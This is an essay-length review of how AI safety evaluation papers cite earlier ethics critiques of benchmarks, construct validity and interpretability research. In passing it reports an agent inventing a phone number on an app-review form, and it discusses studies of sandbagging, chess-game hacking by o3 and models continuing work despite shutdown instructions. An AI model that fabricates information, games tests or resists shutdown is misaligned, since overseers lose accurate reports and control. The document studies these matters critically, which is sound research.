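A category passes if the number in the middle column is the larger one. Four of the ten categories pass, three of them by less than 0.01, so the evidence that benchmarks measure concrete harms well is weak. There is much stronger evidence that they disagree about hate, politics and privacy, though Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched categories by name, and two benchmarks may put different kinds of request under "privacy". That would itself be a problem for anyone who relies on the label to interpret the score. The result fits Jacobs and Wallach's argument that measures of fairness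 can conflict because their makers understand the concept differently.

### What the three citations do

All three critiques appear in one paragraph of the related work section. Khan and Hadfield-Menell write that Jacobs and Wallach introduced measurement modelling to the study of fairness and traced many harms to a mismatch between a construct and the way people measure it. They write that Blodgett and colleagues applied this approach to four fairness benchmarks and catalogued their pitfalls, in particular the lack of a clear account of what each benchmark measures. Both summaries are fair, and a newcomer would learn from them what each paper contributed.

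The sentence that cites Raji and colleagues is less helpful. It says that more recent work "extends these frameworks", cites their paper, and then describes a four-level framework that Wallach and others published in 2025, without explaining what Raji and colleagues argued. It also misleadingly presents their paper as a later extension of two others. All three papers appeared in the same year, and although Raji and colleagues cited Jacobs and Wallach, their main complaint was about benchmarks presented as tests of general ability.

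That complaint is directly relevant to Khan and Hadfield-Menell's paper. They conclude that a safety score depends on the testing procedure and is not an intrinsic property of the model, and that people should limit their safety claims to what they have evidence for. They credit the principle that broader claims need stronger evidence to *Measurement to Meaning*, a 2025 paper by Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues. In their introduction, they present the experiment as a response to "recent measurement-theoretic critiques of generative AI evaluation", but they name only the 2025 papers by Wallach's and Salaudeen's teams and mention none of the three critiques.

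Khan and Hadfield-Menell could delete the reference to Raji without changing anything else. Deleting the references to Jacobs and Wallach and to Blodgett would remove some history but leave the method intact. The method does depend on a 1959 paper by the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske, which is the source of its comparison of correlations. Jacobs and Wallach discuss the same two ideas, convergent and discriminant validity, but Khan and Hadfield-Menell needed the procedure, so they were right to cite the people who devised it. Related work sections are also meant to give history, and most citations do no more than that.

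### Citing the critics for part of what they said

Kapoor and colleagues cite Jacobs and Wallach, along with Raji and colleagues, in one short sentence, where they name "limited construct validity" as a fundamental problem with benchmarks. The citation is brief, but the case for their own method starts from this problem. They argue that benchmark scores can be too high, because a task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train on. They argue that scores can also be too low, for example when an agent that could do the job gets stuck on a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The AI ethics critics had mostly worried about scores that are too high, so the point about low scores goes beyond their critiques.

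The proposed remedy is to give an agent one long task and read the record of what it did. In their first trial, Kapoor and colleagues had an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write a simple breathing-exercise app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Writing and submitting the app cost about $25, and checking for Apple's approval over the next ten days cost about $975 more. The record showed two problems that a pass-or-fail score would have missed. The agent lost track of its login details, which required one avoidable intervention, and it made up a phone number for Apple's review form.

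Raji and colleagues had also recommended studying a system's errors closely. Kapoor and colleagues don't cite them for that, and take their examples from recent experiments at AI companies and elsewhere. Their first recommendation to other evaluators is to state explicitly which capability they are measuring. This is close to the main demand of Jacobs and Wallach, who aren't cited for it. Few authors cite a paper again each time they discuss its subject, so these omissions aren't necessarily stingy.

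The open-world paper says that the concern about benchmarks builds on "a longer line of critiques of NLP benchmarking practice", and cites the papers on Dynabench and HELM. Dynabench is a platform on which people write test items that fool current models, and HELM is a large collection of tests for language models. Both papers criticised existing benchmarks while presenting a replacement. Rishi Bommasani co-wrote both the HELM paper and the open-world paper. A reader who follows these references will find people who wanted better benchmarks, but may miss those who doubted what benchmarks can do.

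Yu and colleagues cite Raji and colleagues only for the definition of a benchmark, much as Li and colleagues do. Papers seem to be adopting this definition more than the criticism of benchmarks.

Yu and colleagues make better use of Jacobs and Wallach, citing them for the point that common safety metrics, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses, differ from the harm that occurs in the world. Jacobs and Wallach had written about court decisions and healthcare, so this applies their idea to a new case. For example, in one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused 81% of requests for sexual content and 85% of those involving violence or extremism, which suggests it is about equally safe in both categories. But in a large collection of real chatbot conversations, sexual content came up in 5.9% of queries and violence or extremism in 0.8%. Multiplying each share by the model's compliance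 rate, Yu and colleagues estimate about 115 potentially harmful answers per 10,000 queries for sexual content and about 12 for violence or extremism. They offer these figures as rough illustrations, since the people in the collection may not be typical users.

Their review also suggests that many makers of safety benchmarks have not taken the critics' advice. Only 79 of the 210 benchmarks explicitly base their definitions or metrics on an established framework, regulation or social standard. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity of harm, and 14 of those include a principled reason for the cutoffs. Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative because they coded the benchmarks by hand.

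When Yu and colleagues discuss validity problems as such, however, they cite Bean, Salaudeen and Wallach and their respective colleagues, all from 2025.

### Works that cite none of the critiques

Apollo Research knew at least some of the ethics literature. Its post credits Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru for new evaluation techniques, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues for model cards (short standard descriptions of a model), and Raji and colleagues for a 2020 framework for auditing algorithms. Gebru and Mitchell later co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots* with Bender. Apollo therefore credits several of the critics, but not for their critiques of benchmarks. A search for Raji's name alone would wrongly count the post as citing those critiques.

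In the next paragraph, Apollo lists ImageNet and GLUE among the classic benchmarks that have accompanied progress in machine learning. Raji and colleagues had criticised these two benchmarks in detail in 2021. Later Apollo asks how evaluators can avoid "bad proxies", again without mentioning anyone who had worked on the question. Its list of research that points towards a science of evals consists mainly of technical papers on topics such as prompt wording, statistical power and the choice of metric. The list shows which literature came to mind first, but Apollo says that its search was not exhaustive and invites readers to suggest additions, so it is hard to accuse it of overstating its originality.

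Romero-Alvarado and colleagues take their idea of a construct directly from psychology, citing Cronbach and Meehl and a 1995 article by Messick. They want to measure a model's propensities, or tendencies, rather than its capabilities. More capability is always better for a task, but a tendency can be too strong or too weak. For example, an investor can lose everything by taking too much risk, or be so averse to risk that they never invest.

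Their model therefore gives each test item a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*. A system whose tendency *t* lies well between them will probably succeed. The basic formula multiplies two S-shaped curves, σ(*a*(*t* − *l*)) × σ(*a*(*u* − *t*)), where *a* sets their steepness. The first curve is near zero when the tendency is too weak, and the second is near zero when it is too strong. A further adjustment makes the probability of success reach 1 in the middle. Suppose a system that tends to favour red has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red makes it choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does, so the item has a wider range.

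The team defined each tendency in writing and set a scale from −3 to +3 before scoring any items. Jacobs and Wallach had asked for this, as had Blodgett, but psychologists had asked for it earlier, and the team credits the psychologists. Adding measures of tendencies to measures of capability slightly improved predictions of which questions a model would get right on benchmarks that the team had not used to fit the predictor.

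Romero-Alvarado and colleagues make a more important omission when they cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs as examples of how researchers currently measure tendencies. They criticise such tests for reducing behaviour to a single number and for other faults, but call them "informative as monitoring indicators". They don't mention that Blodgett and colleagues had examined samples from both datasets and judged at least 94% of the test pairs to be flawed. That finding is about these specific datasets, so it could not have come from a psychology textbook. Two of the co-authors, Hernández-Orallo and Martínez-Plumed, also contribute to the newsletter that had warned Apollo about reinventing the wheel. However, the two datasets appear in only one sentence of a literature review, and the experiments don't use them.

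Nguyen and Fithian devote a section to construct validity without citing anyone for the term. METR measures the length of a software task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, and an AI system's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's original method assumes that each doubling of task length makes tasks harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the relationship from METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 systems, and found that difficulty barely rises between two and thirty minutes. Raising a system's horizon from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than raising it from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

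Nguyen and Fithian list five questions that anyone should ask about a time-horizon measure. One is whether the tasks represent real work, so that solving them means the system is "capable" in the sense people care about. This is close to Raji and colleagues' objection to general benchmarks. Nguyen and Fithian assume the answer is yes and concentrate on two statistical questions. They say that many others have addressed the question about real work, and cite notes by METR staff, a study of labour-market tasks, and blog and forum posts about the METR graph. Researchers on time horizons evidently have their own debate about validity. Omitting the AI ethics critiques did little harm to the paper, since none of them would have revealed the flat stretch.

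Some calls for rigour are about statistics rather than validity. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024), of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the literature on evaluations "has largely ignored the literature from other sciences" on analysing experiments. Unlike Jacobs and Wallach, he is concerned with chance error. He treats a test's questions as a random sample from all the questions its makers could have asked, and calculates how far the score might be off by chance. A coding test with 164 questions can have a standard error of about three percentage points, so a three-point gap between two models may be due to chance. When several questions concern the same passage of text, the uncertainty can be three times as large as the usual formula suggests. Miller says he takes no position on the qualitative merits of particular tests, and he leaves open whether they measure the intended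 skill.

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses validity and attributes the concept to "psychometric theory". It tests how much 12 commercial models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, with separate measures of what a model knows, how well it resists persistent requests, and how usable its answers are when it gives in. It does not combine these measures into one score, because they use different units and a model can do well on one and badly on another. Its automatic scorer ranked answers in roughly the same order as three human experts did but scored them around 20 points higher on a 100-point scale, so the paper uses it only to compare models. *FUSE* mentions "critiques of benchmark practice" as a source of design principles and takes three points from them: fixed sets of questions become too easy, benchmark makers often ignore their own field's advice, and poor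 design can rank systems in the wrong order. All three points are technical, and the passage does not mention that critics had raised any other kind.

### The papers of 2025 and their authors

Khan and Hadfield-Menell call *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, a position paper by Wallach and colleagues, the most prominent of the recent critiques. Its framework has four levels. For hate speech, the background concept is everything people mean by the term, and the systematised concept is the definition a particular team chooses. The measurement instrument is the team's test requests and scorer, and the measurement is the resulting number. Evaluators can go wrong between any two levels. Jacobs and Wallach had distinguished mainly between a construct and its measurement, so the newer framework makes choosing a definition a separate step. This is useful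 for safety benchmarks, whose makers often go straight from a word in a company's policy to a list of requests.

The table leaves this paper out because its authors include several of the original critics, among them Wallach, Jacobs, Blodgett and Solon Barocas, a co-author of *Language (Technology) is Power*. Its citations of the earlier critiques are partly self-citations, so they don't show whether anyone else has noticed those critiques. The same applies to the review by Bean and colleagues, which carefully credits Raji and colleagues for the definition of a benchmark, because Raji is also a co-author of the review. Salaudeen and colleagues include none of the original critics, though their co-author Angelina Wang also worked on Wallach's paper.

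In this sample, the newer papers have not replaced the older ones in reference lists. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite all three papers from 2025 as well as the critiques from 2021, and so do Yu and colleagues. But they tend to cite the older papers for background and the newer ones for the argument that bears on their own work. There are good reasons for this, since the newer papers are about generative AI, and a review of hundreds of benchmarks is better evidence of a widespread problem than an essay about two. Wallach, Jacobs, Blodgett and Raji still get some of the credit because each worked on one of the three newer papers. Less credit goes to people who worked on the original critiques but not the newer papers, such as Amandalynne Paullada, who worked on Raji's museum paper.

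Conversely, Kapoor and colleagues cite the two critiques from 2021 for construct validity but none of the three papers from 2025. Cozmin Ududec of the UK AI Security Institute co-wrote both their paper and Bean and colleagues' review, so ignorance cannot explain why they left that review out. Perhaps nobody thought the sentence needed another reference, or the paper had to be short. If authors leave out their own relevant work for such ordinary reasons, they probably leave out other people's for the same reasons.

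### What happened to the other claims

Five of the seven citations in the sample are about validity in some form, and the other two attribute no criticism to the work cited. All of the critiques also argued that somebody's interests shape the numbers, and Raji's paper, which three of the six works cite, argued against leaderboards too, but none of the seven citations is for either argument.

Safety evaluators do sometimes raise these subjects. Kapoor and colleagues warn that pursuing benchmark scores can lead developers towards models that guess on medical questions, which helps on a multiple-choice test but could harm patients. Yu and colleagues draw on a 2024 paper that compares AI research to a sport when they discuss leaderboards, and cite Goodhart's and Campbell's laws, two older statements of the idea that people will game a measure once it becomes a target. They also ask benchmark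 makers to say whose values lie behind a judgement of harm, and point out that demographic groups can rate the same scenario differently, citing a study by two of their own team. They cite the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the warning that easily understood metrics can satisfy companies and scholars while missing questions of justice. Their paper, the only one in the sample that discusses interests at length, therefore credits people who work on ethics, but doesn't credit these critics on this point.

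In some cases, it is easy to explain why the other papers don't mention these critiques. Whose interests count has little to do with whether two-minute tasks are as hard as thirty-minute ones. Technical ideas are also easier to borrow than political ones. An evaluator can add a definition or a second scorer to her test in a week, but she can do little by herself about who gets to define harm.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell point out that laws that require evaluations without saying what counts as valid evidence let developers choose the requests, scorers and thresholds behind their safety claims. They make this argument about power without citing the critics, and they don't ask who wrote the definitions of harm. That question is hard to avoid for benchmarks of harmful requests, because all five take their categories from AI companies' usage policies, so the companies have helped decide what counts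 as harm in tests of their own products. The benchmarks agree least on hate, political campaigning and privacy, where people outside the companies are most likely to want a say.

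## Who says that safety researchers are rediscovering old points, and is the charge fair?

Three of the six safety evaluation works cite none of the critiques from AI ethics, but hardly anyone seems to have complained about this omission. People in several fields do complain that AI researchers ignore earlier work, but they have different neglected work in mind, and most of them are not talking about safety evaluators.

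### Who accuses whom

The reply to Apollo Research in the February 2024 AI Evaluation Digest has the narrowest target, a single blog post. The newsletter's writers weren't hostile to Apollo; their first issue, *2023 July “AI Evaluation” Digest* (2023), had announced its launch. But they kept some distance from safety policy, explaining in *2023 November “AI Evaluation” Digest* (2023) that they included news about safety evaluations because it affected evaluation research, not necessarily because they supported the policies.

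When the writers summarised their reply, they did not say whose earlier work Apollo was repeating. Given their background, they probably meant psychological testing or earlier AI evaluation research rather than AI ethics.

A few months later, John Burden of Cambridge University made a much broader complaint. In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, he describes a "rich scientific literature that has mostly gone ignored within AI evaluation" (Burden, 2024). He means research on measuring the minds of people and animals, and he accuses everyone who evaluates AI, which would include the makers of fairness benchmarks. One of his examples is Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of pattern puzzles that psychologists use to measure how well people handle unfamiliar problems. In the 1990s, computer programs outscored most people on these puzzles after their designers had translated the puzzles into a convenient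 form by hand, but nobody concluded that the programs were good at unfamiliar problems. Burden thinks people should be equally careful when a language model passes a bar exam, since the exam's makers assumed the candidates would be human.

Burden also gives a reason why AI researchers might have neglected this literature. Many of its statistical methods compare a subject with a population of similar subjects, and it is unclear whether a handful of large models, each built differently, form a population. Some of the work therefore needs adapting before researchers can apply it to AI. Burden takes the concept of construct validity from Cronbach and Meehl, so the idea he says researchers are reinventing is almost seventy years old.

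Among the ethics-side critics, Emily Bender comes closest to saying that safety researchers are rediscovering old points, though her criticism is of machine learning researchers in general. In slides for a talk to linguists, Bender (2024) objected to the field's "devaluing of domain expertise" and said that when she reviews papers, she often thinks the authors don't know the first thing about how language works. She was criticizing the neglect of linguistics rather than of earlier benchmark critiques.

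A search under Deborah Raji's name found no complaint from her that safety evaluators had failed to credit the critiques. Nobody ran the same search for Blodgett, Jacobs or Wallach, and academics often air such grievances on social media, so one of them may well have complained. Raji and Wallach have worked with people from the companies whose models safety evaluators test. They co-wrote *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) with researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among others. The paper, which says static benchmarks "face validity challenges", appeared fourteen months after Apollo called for a science of evals.

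Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, names competition for attention and resources as the main source of conflict between the two fields. Häggström, a mathematician who says his heart is mostly on the safety side, expected to find each camp telling the other to be quiet, but found that such demands came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. Credit is a kind of attention, so this conflict is related to the charge of rediscovery, but a person can think that safety research gets too much press without believing that it borrows ideas.

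### The charge against Apollo, step by step

Spelled out, the charge of reinventing the wheel has five premises:

1. Somebody published the point earlier.
2. The later author makes the same point.
3. The later author could easily have found the earlier work.
4. The later author did not cite it.
5. The later author had a duty to find it and cite it.

All five have to be true. Apollo's post is the natural test case because a newsletter publicly accused it of rediscovering old points. It should be compared with Jacobs and Wallach's earlier *Measurement and Fairness*, though the newsletter's writers may have had other work in mind.

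One part of Apollo's post had been published before, the group of questions under the heading "Are we measuring the right quantity?" Most of the post's evidence is about prompts, including a finding that formatting changes alone can shift a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Apollo cites the researchers who found this.

**Is it the same point?** In 2024, Apollo Research asked whether there is "a systematic way to get conceptual clarity" about what a test measures. Jacobs and Wallach had described one three years earlier, in which researchers state the concept they want to measure, then check the measure for seven kinds of validity. Apollo's worry that a test for violent language might catch only the obvious cases is about what Jacobs and Wallach call content validity. Apollo also asked how to quantify one's confidence that a definition captures the concept. Jacobs and Wallach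 don't say how to do that, so the question was still reasonable.

The rest of the post has less in common with the critiques. Apollo wants to know the most a model can do, because a model that fails a test of hacking skill may pass once somebody finds a better prompt. Its example comes from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Google's Gemini Ultra beat OpenAI's GPT-4 with one prompting technique and lost to it with another, and days later Microsoft published a further technique that narrowly beat Gemini's record. The ethics-side critiques contain little about this, apart from a footnote in *Stochastic Parrots*.

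**Could Apollo easily have found it?** All three works that Apollo credits for fairness and accountability research appeared at the annual conference now called FAccT. Jacobs and Wallach presented *Measurement and Fairness* there in 2021, a year after the auditing paper that Apollo cites. Apollo could also have found it through other sources. *2023 November "AI Evaluation" Digest* listed a position paper that argued for using psychometrics to evaluate AI, about two months before Apollo posted. Apollo's list of promising research includes a guide to running cognitive tests on language models.

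All this is easier to see in hindsight, and the paper's title doesn't help. Still, Apollo's researchers knew the right shelf.

Apollo left out all six critiques, but it did not ignore AI ethics. It also asked readers for additions to its list, which is more than most authors do. In the summer of 2026 the list on its website still contained none of the critiques, so either nobody suggested them or Apollo did not add them. Such an invitation leaves it mostly to the people whose papers are missing to come across the post, notice the gap and write in.

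Apollo can be defended for not finding and citing the earlier work because it was writing a blog post, which readers don't expect to have the references of a review article. Its authors called the post "a call for action and coordination and not a solution outline".

Two things weaken this defence. First, the post calls for science funders, government institutes and AI companies to fund research on its open questions. People who request money to answer a question should check whether somebody already has, wherever they publish the request. Second, the post recommends learning from mature disciplines. It mentions physics for its strict threshold of statistical significance and compares the development of evals at length with that of aviation, but it doesn't mention psychology or educational testing, where researchers have argued for decades about whether a test measures the right thing.

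The charge is fair for one group of questions in Apollo's post, which was mostly about other matters, and one sentence citing Jacobs and Wallach would have answered it. The omission is minor because Apollo called its questions preliminary and never claimed to be the first to ask them.

### Why anyone should cite earlier work

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of why credit matters to scientists in a 1957 lecture on disputes over scientific priority. Once scientists publish a finding, anyone may use it, and they keep only the recognition for having found it, usually in the small form of a citation. Merton noticed that people with nothing to gain often join these disputes on someone else's behalf. He took this as a sign that giving credit is a norm of science as an institution, not just a matter of personal vanity.

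By this argument, Apollo owes the ethics-side critics only modest credit. They borrowed the idea of construct validity from psychologists, who should get part of the credit. Merton also described how an idea can become so familiar that people stop citing anyone for it, as they have with Newton and gravity. Construct validity wasn't yet that familiar to safety evaluators in January 2024, when Apollo described the problem without using the term.

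Feminist scholars such as Sara Ahmed make a different argument, that citations help determine who counts as part of a field. If researchers mostly cite people they already know, the field stays centred on the same people. Each omission may be innocent, but together they fall more heavily on women, people of colour and outsiders. The argument seems relevant here because all six critiques have women as first authors.

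The argument doesn't fit Apollo's post very well, however. Women were also the first authors of the three works on fairness and accountability that Apollo does credit, and the people it leaves out include Cronbach, Meehl and Messick, who were all men. A single post can't prove or refute a claim about who gets left out across a whole field, which would take evidence from many reference lists. The argument is stronger when applied to what the critiques are cited for. The six safety evaluation works keep the technical points about validity but leave out the argument that somebody's interests shape the numbers.

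The usual answer to both arguments is that nobody can read everything, and safety researchers add that they have less time than most. In the Transformer article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, says that three months at the frontier of AI are "like three years in the rest of the world". He gives this as the reason his field often avoids academic conferences, which take at least three months to review a paper. That is a fair reason for skipping peer review, but it doesn't excuse overlooking earlier papers, since finding one takes an afternoon.

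Apollo Research's experience suggests that an afternoon spent reading other people's papers is worthwhile. In *An opinionated evals reading list*, posted on the Alignment Forum, its evals team wrote that people can make a lot of progress while "paying little attention to the literature". In the same sentence, the team added that other people's papers had saved it many months of work. On its own website, Apollo opened the list differently, by describing how much the team had benefited from reading others' papers.

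The duty to look for earlier work should therefore depend on what an author claims. An author who claims to be first should search widely, including in fields that use different terms for the subject, but one who reports a problem from practice can search less. This standard would excuse much of what safety evaluators write, but it would not excuse a request for funding.

Others object that a token citation repairs very little. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's unexplained reference to Raji's paper, for example, does little more than add one to her citation count. This serves Merton's purposes somewhat, since universities consider citation counts in hiring and promotion, but it serves Ahmed's much less because the discussion still leaves out her paper's ideas.

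### The complaint about mechanistic interpretability

A similar dispute is better documented in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an answer. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes two communities that studied the insides of language models separately. One came from natural language processing (NLP). The other calls its work mechanistic interpretability, and many of its members took up the subject because they feared that AI might endanger humanity.

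The split began in research on images. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined "mechanistic interpretability" for a series of articles that started in 2020. He wanted to distinguish his approach from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect a program's answer. Many researchers had come to distrust those methods. His approach was new in image research, but in 2021 he and his colleagues turned to language models, whose inner workings NLP researchers had been studying since about 2016. Those researchers had held a popular workshop on the subject since 2018.

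Saphra and Wiegreffe trace several of the newcomers' methods to earlier work on language, along with problems that the earlier researchers had already found.

| Method | Early work on language | A known problem |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting the lists of numbers that represent words or ideas | 2013 | Some of the patterns had no connection with how a program behaved. |
| Looking at which words a model gives weight to (attention) | 2015 | By 2019, critics doubted that this explains a model's answers. |
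| Training a small program to detect information inside a model (probing) | 2016 | Many probes seemed to find more in random numbers than in a trained model. |
| Finding single neurons that respond to one thing, such as sentiment | 2017 | One neuron often responds to several unrelated things. |

Probing shows why it matters to know the literature. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to find nouns inside a language model, and it is right 90% of the time. This is evidence that the model keeps track of nouns only if the probe does worse on a model filled with random numbers. If it does equally well there, the probe has learned to find nouns by itself. NLP researchers learned to make this comparison after others criticised them for leaving it out, and a newcomer who reinvents probing may have to learn the same lesson again.

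Several NLP researchers complained on social media. Yonatan Belinkov welcomed one new paper as important work but said it failed to engage with a large body of research from the previous five years. Jacob Andreas wrote that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Even in this dispute, it is not always clear who belongs to the accused group. Belinkov addressed his complaint to Andy Zou and Dan Hendrycks, among others. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, but according to Transformer he has himself called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided".

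The strongest evidence for the charge is a wrong attribution of activation patching, which tests whether part of a model matters for an answer by copying that part's activity from one run into another and seeing whether the answer changes. In his popular guide to mechanistic interpretability, Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the field, credited the technique to a 2022 paper. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two other teams had applied it to neural networks in 2020. They also found that popular guides often start their history of the field in 2021 or 2022, so newcomers may never hear of earlier work.

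Saphra and Wiegreffe come from the NLP side, but they consulted Olah and Nanda and do not claim that all of the newcomers' work was old. They credit the newcomers with going beyond earlier work by explaining how pairs of components in a model work together to continue a repeated pattern. They also acknowledge that the newcomers more often check their explanations by intervening in the model.

Saphra and Wiegreffe blame both sides. Until the middle of 2023, researchers in mechanistic interpretability mostly published on blogs and forums, talked on Discord and Slack, and met at invitation-only workshops. Many NLP researchers did not know that this community existed, and the interpretability researchers may have mistaken their absence for a lack of interest. Later, as the new field attracted money and students, many NLP researchers began to call their own work mechanistic too.

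The charge of rediscovery is well supported in this case because the accusers name the method, date the earlier paper, and say what the later researchers would have gained from reading it. Nobody has made the charge against Apollo's post in comparable detail. It would also be harder to do, because activation patching is a specific procedure, while the idea that a test may not measure the right thing occurs to many people who give tests. The newcomers in interpretability also studied the same kind of model as their predecessors, often with the same methods, whereas the ethics-side critics had not tested models for dangerous capabilities.

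The specific findings of the critiques are more like activation patching. A researcher who uses StereoSet without knowing about the flaws that Blodgett and her co-authors found in it is like one who trains a probe without a comparison, so in that case the complaint is as fair as Belinkov's.

### Chimpanzees and scheming models

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, also accuse safety researchers of repeating the past. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, so the criticism comes from inside the field. They compare research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers don't want it to have, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

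The best-known ape was Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Researchers were thrilled, but nobody had worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, at first an enthusiast, named his own chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky. He then recorded every interaction between Nim and the trainers and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was sixteen signs asking repeatedly for an orange. After Terrace published his results, funders withdrew from the field.

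Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in the studies of scheming published by mid-2025. Many relied on striking anecdotes or lacked a proper control condition. In one well-known study of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), the researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. This may show only that models follow instructions. In another study, models playing chess against a strong program sometimes "hacked" the game. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as good evidence. But the researchers also counted unexpected moves as hacks, and these may just have been bad moves.

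Summerfield and colleagues also suspect that menacing stories make ordinary behaviour look sinister. Suppose researchers tell a model both to finish its task at all costs and to shut itself down, and it sometimes keeps working. Readers may conclude that it resists being switched off. But the model might waver in the same way if researchers told it to recommend one dessert and also said that another was better, and nobody would be alarmed. They propose testing this. They do not deny that models may scheme, and they say they want better experiments because they take the danger seriously.

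Summerfield and colleagues write that studies of scheming lack construct validity, because researchers have not said what would count as evidence of scheming and what would count as following instructions. This is partly the same argument that Jacobs and Wallach made about fairness. Summerfield and colleagues add that a "tight-knit community" wrote most of the papers, so its members may be prone to groupthink.

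The comparison with the dispute over credit ends there, because Summerfield and colleagues accuse researchers of repeating old mistakes, not of presenting old ideas as new. No one thinks that a paper on scheming must cite the researchers who raised the chimpanzee Washoe. Researchers could fix every fault on the list without knowing the ape-language literature, and citing it would not ensure that they used a control condition. Summerfield and colleagues themselves cite no source for the term "construct validity" in the sentence where they say that the studies lack it.

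## Could safety evaluators have reached the same points independently?

Scientists often make the same discovery without knowing of each other's work, so safety evaluators could have reached some of the critics' points on their own. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus, oxygen and the telephone. They thought an invention was nearly inevitable once the knowledge and tools it required existed.

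In 1961, Robert Merton argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science, a theory that he noted several people had reached independently. He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 cases of multiple discovery, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and two had nine. He thought many discoveries credited to one person would have had a second discoverer if the runner-up had not heard the news and stopped work. He included cases in which the discoverers were years apart, so the three years between Jacobs and Wallach's paper and Apollo's post would not rule out independent discovery.

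A list of discoveries that several people made independently cannot show how common such cases are unless somebody also counts the discoveries that only one person made. The main objection is that people who compile these lists often define a discovery loosely, and a vaguer definition lets more people count as its discoverers. Joseph Priestley isolated oxygen in the 1770s and took it for ordinary air with something removed. Antoine Lavoisier recognised it as a separate component of air and used it to explain burning. It is doubtful that they made the same discovery, although they worked with the same gas.

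It is easy to believe that safety evaluators reached the critics' general claims independently, since many pupils who did badly in an exam must have thought that it did not measure what it was supposed to. It is nearly impossible to believe this of the critics' specific results, such as the flaws in StereoSet, which nobody could have found without checking that benchmark.

Independent discovery is also more plausible when researchers rarely read each other's work. Burden and colleagues sorted more than 125 papers on AI evaluation into six traditions, which they say often develop in isolation and overlook each other's work. They found few papers that combined traditions, but they chose the papers themselves, so their counts don't show how rare such papers are across the field. They say safety evaluations developed largely in response to the risks of language models. Evaluators who started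 from those risks had at least four ways to reach the critics' general points without reading them.

### From exam theory to time horizons

One way to reach the same points independently was to take psychometrics, the science of measuring abilities and other mental traits, directly from psychologists. Kwa, West and colleagues did this in 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced METR's time horizon. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues did it in 2026.

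Their method adapts item response theory, which statisticians developed for exams in the mid-twentieth century. The theory places people's abilities and questions' difficulties on one scale. A person has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when her ability equals its difficulty, and that chance approaches 100% as her ability rises further above it.

Examiners normally estimate both test-takers' abilities and questions' difficulties from the answers. Kwa and colleagues instead defined a task's difficulty as the logarithm of the time skilled people needed to complete it. They write the chance that a model succeeds as σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ is an S-shaped curve, *t* is the human time, *h* is the model's time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. They also calculated an 80% horizon, which was four to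 six times shorter than the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour would therefore succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about ten to fifteen minutes.

This change solves a problem that Burden had seen in borrowing methods from psychology, many of which need a population of similar subjects. Task difficulty is based on how long humans take, so one model's horizon does not depend on how other models did.

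Kwa and colleagues then found validity problems in their own data. They had timed more than 800 human attempts at tasks, mostly by paid contractors. When they gave contractors some real tasks from METR's own software, the contractors took five to eighteen times as long as the staff who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. The measured length of a task therefore depends heavily on who is timed, and the models' success rates fitted the contractors' times but not the maintainers'.

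The team also watched 50 recordings and found that on tasks of five to fifteen minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. The mathematics exam that partly measures reading speed has much the same fault. When the team applied its formula to the contractors, who could work for up to eight hours, it got a horizon of only about an hour and a half. The team thinks this figure is too low because its payment scheme rewarded people for giving up early and moving on. Evaluators can notice such problems without reading a critique of benchmarks, though reading one might have told the team where to look.

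### The older study of AI evaluation

Some computer scientists had studied AI evaluation for years before the critiques appeared. In 2017 José Hernández-Orallo published a book on the subject, *The Measure of All Minds*, and a long article subtitled "from task-oriented to ability-oriented measurement". He proposed using a system's scores to estimate its underlying abilities, instead of treating the scores as the result.

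Burden, who has written several papers with Hernández-Orallo, explains the difference using mazes. An evaluator can report the percentage of mazes that a program solves, or the largest maze that it solves reliably. Adding a hundred easy mazes to the test raises the percentage but doesn't change the largest maze. Only the second figure helps predict how the program will do on a new maze.

He also imagines a program that seems to recognise whether film reviews are positive, but actually identifies the film, looks up its average rating online and answers "positive" if the rating is high. It might do quite well on a benchmark of film reviews without being able to judge the tone of a text. Jacobs and Wallach could have used the same example.

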